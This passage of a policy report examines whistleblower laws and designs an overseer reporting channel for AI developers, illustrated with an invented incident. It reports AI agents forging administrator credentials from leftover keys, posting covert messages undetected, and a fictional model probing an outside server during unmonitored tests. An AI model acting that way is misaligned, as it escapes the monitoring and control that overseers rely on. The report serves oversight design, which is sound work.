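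These safeguards are better suited to catching a careless verifier than one that is afraid of losing a client. The 72 hours begin only when the verifier decides that a risk is imminent, and it can put off that decision by asking for more evidence. The government could reduce the pressure to keep clients by assigning verifiers to developers, or by letting a developer choose one for a fixed term and requiring official approval to dismiss it early. Either change would keep private expertise and some competition.

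Industry critics have the opposite objection. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quoted a complaint about the June draft's "aggressive auditing regime" and its requirements to share data. An outside body that can read everything is a new target for thieves, which is a good reason to control where and how it reads but a weaker reason to let the developer decide what to show it.

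### What companies have published of their own policies

SB 53 requires companies to tell covered employees about their rights, but not to publish their whistleblowing policies. OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024. The policy prohibits retaliation, gives staff a hotline that takes anonymous reports, and recognises their right to go to government agencies. The publication followed a scandal over the agreements OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, told a Senate hearing in September 2024 that people who refused to sign would lose all their equity in the company, and that those who signed could not criticise it or reveal that the agreement existed. OpenAI had abandoned the practice that May, after it became public.

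In the October 2024 version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised an anonymous way to report breaches of the framework to the official responsible for it, and a route to the board if the report was about that official. It also said that no non-disparagement agreement would stop people from raising safety concerns.

When a company publishes its policy, outsiders can compare it with what the company does, and employees can cite it in a dispute. But the company can usually rewrite the policy, and such policies mostly cover complaints made inside the company or to the government. They do not establish when a researcher may answer an evaluator's question, which was the issue in the OpenAI dismissals.

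### Whether any law protects an internal overseer

None of these laws or bills creates an internal overseer role that combines job security, guaranteed access to records and a personal right to report outside the company. SB 53 and the Illinois law come closest, because an overseer employed to assess risk may go to the attorney general without permission. Neither law requires the company to appoint an overseer, give them any information or keep the post. If managers withhold logs, the overseer may not learn enough to have reasonable cause for a report. The FRONTIER Act would give full access and a duty to report to an outside verifier, not an internal overseer.

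| Law | Who reports | To whom | How fast | Protection for secrets and reporters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53: staff | Covered employees may | Attorney general, federal authority, or people in the company who can act | No deadline | Exempt from public records requests; no retaliation |
| California SB 53: companies | Frontier developers must | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours to a suitable authority if lives are at imminent risk | Exempt from public records requests |
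| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Developers must | Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | General state law protects whistleblowers |
| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027) | Developers must; covered employees may | Emergency agency and attorney general; a state hotline for staff | 72 hours for companies, or 24 if lives are at imminent risk | State's public summary omits secrets; no retaliation |
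| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Developers of models with systemic risk must | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Two to 15 days under the Code | Officials must protect trade secrets |
| EU whistleblower directive | Employees, contractors and others may | National authorities or the AI Office | No deadline | Confidential identity; no retaliation; may reveal trade secrets if the conditions are met |
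| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | Employees and contractors could | Federal government, including Congress, or the employer | No deadline | No retaliation |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Developers and licensed verifiers would have to | Department of Commerce | 72 hours for a verifier to refer an imminent risk | Secure submission; no whistleblower section in the summary |

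## A reporting channel for an AI developer, worked through on one incident

Inspectors general, auditors and intelligence staff have each tried parts of a reporting channel that an internal overseer could use, and a frontier developer could combine the parts that worked. Suppose a developer based in California wants to do this and must decide what triggers a report, who receives it, what it contains, who may object, what happens when someone refuses the overseer access, and who controls the overseer's job.

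### What sets off a report and who receives it

The trigger should be danger, whether or not anyone has broken the law. LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on whistleblower protection, warns that some actions that clearly endanger the public may be legal. The trigger also affects how many reports arrive. Company auditors, who must first conclude that a client has probably acted illegally, send about five reports a year, while banks, which must report suspicions, send millions. A short list of events avoids both extremes:

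- Someone has copied model weights without permission.
- A model has escaped its developer's control, even briefly and without doing harm.
- A safeguard that the company says it uses was off or did not work.
- Someone has refused the overseer access, or has punished an employee for talking to the overseer.

The list includes near misses because they can give early warning. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a test in which a model found signing keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to create an administrator credential. According to the letter from the Office of Senator Blumenthal, an OpenAI employee told Time magazine that "related incidents have been happening for a while".

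The overseer tells the board's safety committee about any of these events on the day of discovery. By the next day, the overseer sends the outside recipients a short notice that a report is coming. The report follows after seven days, as with an inspector general's letter about a flagrant problem. If someone has stolen weights or a model is out of control, the overseer sends the report within 24 hours, because fixing the fault does not undo the harm. The overseer also sends a routine report every quarter.

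Common Dreams quotes Arnold and Llerena's view that no government agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the Hugging Face breach. Reporting to one outside body would be simpler, but the developer can come closer to that combination by reporting to two. One is a federal technical office, such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the Department of Commerce, and the other is California's attorney general, who can issue subpoenas and sue. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, by Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, also favours several kinds of recipient, including government and industry, though it has developers do the reporting.

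The overseer writes to both bodies directly. The complaint about Tulsi Gabbard took more than eight months to reach eight members of Congress, partly because its delivery depended on the official it accused.

### What leaves the company and who may object

Each report has an open part, which the overseer can eventually publish, and a sealed annex. The open part states which safeguard failed and when, who knew, how managers replied and what the overseer could not see. Attack methods, model outputs, names and details of the company's defences go in the annex. The EPA's acting inspector general showed in 2019 that dates and refusals can make a case without the underlying evidence.

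The overseer decides what information goes where and marks each omission, as inspectors general do in their reports on contract audits. The overseer also states whether the omissions matter. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, opens with such a statement.

Only named people at the technical office may read the annex, in a secure room. Unlike the congressional leaders who read the Gabbard complaint, they can take notes, which must stay in the room. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes similar precautions. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and lets only the researchers evaluating an unreleased model see the model's outputs. They call the model by a code name such as "playful-panda", even among themselves. METR also warns that confirming it *lacks*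 access to something can give information away. An overseer must be just as careful with the open part, for example by giving only the month of a test if the exact date might reveal who raised the alarm.

The company has until the seventh day to object to particular passages, and only on the grounds that they would help an attacker, expose personal data or reveal a trade secret. A disputed passage moves to the annex, and the rest goes out on time. A reader at the technical office then has ten days to decide whether to move the passage back. Similarly, department heads who stop an inspector general's inquiry must choose from a list of grounds and explain their choice to Congress.

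Outside evaluators have had to accept much weaker terms. Redwood Research says OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published account of the Hugging Face inquiry. In METR's four-company assessment, the companies could redact information about themselves. They saw the final report a week before METR planned to publish it, but could not veto it. That suggests a week's notice is workable, although any company could have silently withdrawn from the assessment beforehand.

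### Access to records and the overseer's job

The overseer logs every request for access, with its date, the system involved and the answer. A request that gets no answer within five working days counts as a refusal, because the FBI and Homeland Security showed how long officials can delay without formally refusing. The board hears of a refusal immediately, and the outside recipients hear of it in the next report or after 30 days, whichever comes first. If the records are about to disappear, the outside recipients hear within a day.

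The log also covers limits on scope. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only events between 7 and 13 July. A reader unaware of this might conclude that METR and Redwood had found nothing wrong in June.

The board committee appoints the overseer for a single five-year term and sets aside the budget in advance, in a fund like the one Caputo recommends. Nobody who has worked for the chief executive in the past two years can take the post, because an inspector general who had advised the head of Veterans Affairs later reduced what her office told outsiders. The company can dismiss the overseer only for misconduct or failure to do the job. Closing the post counts as dismissal, as the German data protection officer's case suggests it should.

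An independent arbitrator reviews any dismissal of the overseer before it takes effect, and both outside recipients get the reasons 30 days ahead. A dismissal without that notice is void. The inspectors general whom Trump dismissed in 2025 had no such rule, and a court ruled that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them. If the company suspects the overseer of leaking, it can cut off the overseer's access the same day but must keep paying them while the arbitrator reviews the evidence. A deputy whom the committee appointed in advance takes over.

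### An invented incident, day by day

Larkfield is an imaginary frontier developer with an unreleased model called Heron. Larkfield promises in its published safety framework to monitor every test in which a model can run its own code.

On day 1, a Monday, the overseer compares the list of Heron's tests with the monitoring records and finds 212 tests, spread over the previous 19 days, that nobody monitored. A research manager had switched the monitor off because it slowed the work. Larkfield deletes network logs after 30 days, so the logs from the earliest of these tests will start to disappear on day 12. The overseer asks for the logs from all 212.

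Managers switch the monitor back on but say the gap does not matter, because the tests ran in an isolated environment and nothing went wrong. The overseer replies that without the monitor they might not have noticed if something had. According to the Blumenthal letter, OpenAI missed nearly 20,000 covert messages that its agents posted on public websites over several weeks.

| Day | What the board committee learns | What the outside recipients learn | What the public learns |
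|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody monitored 212 tests, and the overseer wants the logs | Nothing | Nothing |
| 2 | The overseer has sent the notice | The overseer has a serious finding about monitoring; the report is due on day 8 | Nothing |
| 4 | Managers reply in writing that the tests were isolated | Nothing new | Nothing |
| 6 | The logs show that in three tests Heron tried to reach an outside server and failed | Nothing new | Nothing |
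| 8 | The final report | Both get the open part with the managers' reply; four people at the technical office get the annex | Nothing |
| 30 | The technical office wants Larkfield to repeat the 212 tests with the monitor on | The attorney general learns of the request | Nothing |
| 68 | The results of the repeated tests | The same results | The open part, with a summary of the results |

The logs largely settle the dispute. The isolation held, as managers had said, but they were wrong that nothing had happened. On day 7, managers object to two passages. One gives the server's address, which could help an attacker, so the overseer moves it to the annex. The other is a statement that a research manager approved switching off the monitor. The statement is embarrassing, but that is not one of the permitted grounds, so the overseer keeps it and leaves out the manager's name.

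The technical office might still agree with management that the risk was small. If so, Larkfield has lost some staff time and been somewhat embarrassed, but outsiders know that someone competent has checked.

### When managers stall

Now suppose Larkfield's managers neither hand over the logs nor refuse. On day 2 the legal department says it must review them first. On day 5 it asks what the overseer expects to find. On day 7 a senior executive offers full access the following week if the overseer will hold back the report.

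The overseer sends it anyway on day 8. The EPA's acting inspector general similarly refused to withdraw his letter when the agency offered an interview on the last day. Day 8 is also the fifth working day since the request, so the request now counts as refused. The overseer cannot say whether Heron tried to do anything, but the open part can give the number of unmonitored tests, the dates of the three evasive replies and the day the logs will start to disappear. The attorney general has four days to demand that Larkfield keep the logs, and can follow up with a subpoena.

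The board has known since day 1 and could have ordered the managers to cooperate. If the board sided with the managers, the report still goes out, with the directors' reasons attached. If Larkfield suspends the overseer on day 9 for "mishandling information", the deputy already has the draft and the access log, and both recipients can ask about the timing of the suspension.

However, the attorney general may act too slowly, and once the logs are gone nobody can establish what Heron did. Larkfield could prevent this by setting its systems to stop deleting records when the overseer requests them. A similar safeguard would have helped the auditors who lost access to FEMA's records of its visits to disaster survivors.

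### When the outside recipient buries the report

In another version, Larkfield cooperates fully but the technical office does nothing. Its director may want to avoid a quarrel with an important company just before an election, or its few experts may be busy with another developer. The overseer cannot easily tell which, so the remedy should not depend on proving why the office did not act.

The office agreed when it joined the arrangement to say within 30 days what it would do with each report. When day 38 passes without an answer, the overseer tells the attorney general, who has had the open part for a month. The overseer then offers the annex to four readers named by the attorney general, and these may include outside experts. The open part becomes public on day 68 unless both recipients ask in writing for a delay, so one friendly official cannot keep it secret.

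A federal office might try to have the material classified, which could prevent publication. The overseer could probably still tell the attorney general that a report exists, as Michael Atkinson did with Congress in 2019. That would help only if the attorney general used their own powers. A recipient without such powers can only ask for cooperation. When a Senate subcommittee invited Sam Altman to a hearing on rogue AI agents in September 2026, he declined, according to its chairman, Josh Hawley (Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

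### How many people should read the annex

Each additional reader makes a leak more likely. If every reader has a 1% chance of leaking, independently of the others, the chance that none of *n* readers leaks is 0.99ⁿ, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That is about 4% for four readers, 8% for eight and 39% for 50.

The same arithmetic shows why a second recipient can be worth the risk. Suppose each recipient has a 30% chance of burying a report. If their decisions are independent, the chance that both bury it is 9%. Bringing in the attorney general's four readers raises the chance of a leak by about four percentage points and lowers the chance of burial by 21 points. That is probably a good trade if the annex contains Heron's logs, but it might not be if the annex contains instructions for making a pathogen.

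These percentages are illustrative, since nobody has measured how often readers of such reports leak. The assumption that each reader's risk is independent is also doubtful. If all the readers use one computer system with a 5% chance of a break-in, the total risk rises to about 12% for eight readers and 43% for 50, and removing readers will not reduce the 5% risk they share. Even careful organisations are targets. METR disclosed in its *Updates* that attackers had stolen one of its access keys in 2026, although the key was for public models and METR believes they got nothing sensitive.

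The 1% is unlikely to stay constant either. A reader who is one of 50 may expect to escape notice, which is harder in a group of four because investigators would quickly find the source of a leak. A security specialist and a politician's aide also face different temptations. The formula also treats all leaks alike, although leaking a date does far less damage than leaking a working attack.

### Proposals for escalation and standing outside access

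In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) imagines that the US government has taken over development of the most advanced AI. Technical teams would report to the project's leaders, internal auditors and a separate risk team every quarter or so. They would also report whenever the computing power behind a model grew by a set amount or a model showed a listed ability. The thresholds for reporting would be well below those for stopping work. Larkfield could adopt the computing-power trigger, because new abilities may appear between quarterly reports.

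For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, a system US agencies have used since 1959 to send urgent warnings to the president and other top officials. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time to deliver critical intelligence to the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. The State Department still runs drills that aim to deliver a message in under ten minutes. A developer and its outside recipients could hold similar drills to check that someone answers at night and has permission to open the annex.

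For slower disagreements, the proposal borrows from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, where an employee can take a technical objection to a panel of three, ideally experts outside the employee's chain of command. A surrogate could speak for an employee who wanted to stay anonymous. Such a panel could have heard the dispute over Heron's monitor within the seven days and attached its opinion to the report. The proposal would also let any technical employee halt a training run immediately, though prolonging the halt would require increasingly senior approval. A reporting channel alone gives nobody that power, so Larkfield could have kept testing Heron until the board acted.

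But the proposal relies on government powers that a private company does not have. Congress would give the project's board legal authority over major decisions, and a special inspector general might audit its safety work. At Larkfield, the directors could ignore the panel, and the outside recipients would have to notice if they did.

Other proposals would put outsiders permanently inside the company. In a 2026 essay, Leicht, who writes on AI policy, recommends that a few third-party evaluators work at each developer, where they would read internal messages and logs, question executives and report directly to government. They would watch the company as a whole, because dangerous decisions about training may come long before the company has a product to test. The evaluators would have little power, and officials would decide what to do with their findings.

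Some evidence suggests that outsiders can do useful work of this kind. METR lists two three-week exercises in 2026. In one, a METR employee tested Anthropic's internal monitoring of its AI agents, and in the other, METR and Redwood employees tested OpenAI's. The testers found new vulnerabilities in both systems. Someone doing this permanently at Larkfield might have noticed within days that the monitor was off. But the exercises were temporary, and METR's work so far has depended on companies agreeing to it.

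METR acknowledges that this dependence affects its work. In its four-company assessment, it had a fairly high bar for challenging the companies' redactions and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. Leicht expects evaluators to become tougher once the government requires developers to admit them. That seems likely, though evaluators would then depend on officials for their position, and Leicht concedes that they could still become too close to the people they work beside. Rotating evaluators and using several organisations would help, but few organisations are ready. Leicht considers METR the closest to being able to do the whole job and thinks Apollo Research is getting there, but that the others are still far from it.

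Evaluators can also report directly to a legislature. METR's president testified at the hearing Altman declined to attend (Painter 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). METR has separately called for independent investigations into the causes of serious incidents (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*).

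If evaluators worked at every developer, an overseer would have less need of a separate channel, but the evaluators would still have to know what to ask for. An overseer with a right to see all records could show them where to look, and the evaluators could raise the matter without fear of losing their jobs at the company. The two arrangements work best together, and a developer can start the overseer's channel without waiting for evaluators to hire more people.

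### Objections to the channel

The most serious objection is that staff will stop talking to the overseer. Leicht predicts that if officials from the National Security Agency joined a safety team's chat channel, it "would go quiet", and staff may react similarly to an overseer who writes to the attorney general. Larkfield can reduce this risk by keeping interview notes out of reports, putting names only in the annex and telling staff in advance what the overseer must pass on. Staff may also fall silent when, as Korbak and colleagues wrote of OpenAI, everyone is "left guessing where the line is". Clear rules would remove that uncertainty, but not an engineer's fear that an honest admission will reach a prosecutor. To see whether staff are holding back, Larkfield could track how many problems they voluntarily bring to the overseer before and after the channel opens.

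False alarms will happen, especially if near misses count as triggers. Each one takes up experts' time, and a company that often has to answer them may stop taking the overseer seriously. But a false alarm is much less disruptive than an unnecessary halt to training, because work continues while the recipients read the report. The managers' reply is sent with the report, so recipients of a weak finding also see the best argument against it. The quarterly report could also list past false alarms. If the list grows long, the board and the recipients can narrow the triggers together, but the company should not be able to narrow them alone during a dispute.

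The objection about leaks is strongest for the annex. METR itself argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that transparency sometimes weakens security and that developers need not share everything. The overseer can often send the open part alone and let the technical office decide whether it needs the annex. If it does, its staff could read the evidence at Larkfield, so no copy would leave the building.

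Legal privilege does not cover the underlying facts, so it causes fewer problems than companies may claim. The overseer can report that the monitor was off for 19 days without repeating what counsel said about it. The overseer needs a lawyer from outside Larkfield's legal department to sort the documents. Both the open part and the annex leave out legal advice.

A government recipient may also have political motives. A federal official could ignore a report about a friendly company or use a minor one to punish a company that had criticised the president. Adding a second recipient is a good defence against neglect, but it does little to prevent misuse because it gives another politician the chance to exploit the report. For example, an attorney general running for governor may want a case against a famous company. Sending both bodies the same open part makes selective quotation easier to expose.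 A law could also forbid officials to use reports for anything except safety and law enforcement.

Using private evaluators instead of officials would not avoid politics. In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, Curi (2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long campaigned on AI risk.

### What a company can do alone and what needs a law

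Larkfield could adopt most of the rules by a vote of its board and a contract with the overseer.

| Choice | What the company can do alone | What needs a law |
|---|---|---|
| Triggers | Adopt the list and the quarterly report | Make every developer use the same list |
| Recipients | Give the overseer written permission to report to both | Oblige them to read reports and answer on time |
| Open part and annex | Let the overseer divide the report | Punish officials who leak the annex; limit how they use reports |
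| Objections | Accept the permitted grounds and the time limit | Give the technical office's decision legal force |
| Refused access | Keep the log and stop the deletion of records | Let the recipients compel the company to hand over records |
| The overseer's job | Grant a fixed term, a budget and protection from dismissal | Prevent a later board from withdrawing them |

The rules on access and on reporting to the board would fit into internal audit as Gomez and colleagues describe it, so companies with such a team would already have part of the channel. In the Heron case, California law would probably also protect the overseer's report to the attorney general, because Larkfield ignored its own published framework. That protection would be less certain if Larkfield had never promised to use the monitor.

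A voluntary channel is weakest when the company no longer wants it, because the directors who signed the overseer's contract could amend the policy behind it, or a new board could pay the overseer to leave. Larkfield could make this harder by giving an outside party, such as a trust with no financial interest in the company, the right to enforce the contract in court. It could also promise to give 90 days' public notice before changing the rules, so that any open report would reach the recipients under the old rules.

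Legislators have begun to provide some of what companies cannot. California recently enacted Senate Bill 813 and Assembly Bill 1405, on audits and independent safety assessments, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Leicht doubts that Congress will act soon and suggests that the White House tell developers to admit evaluators, since few would risk refusing. The same pressure could persuade developers to let their overseers report concerns outside the company. But the White House could withdraw an informal request as easily as it made it, and the overseer would have no legal right to object.
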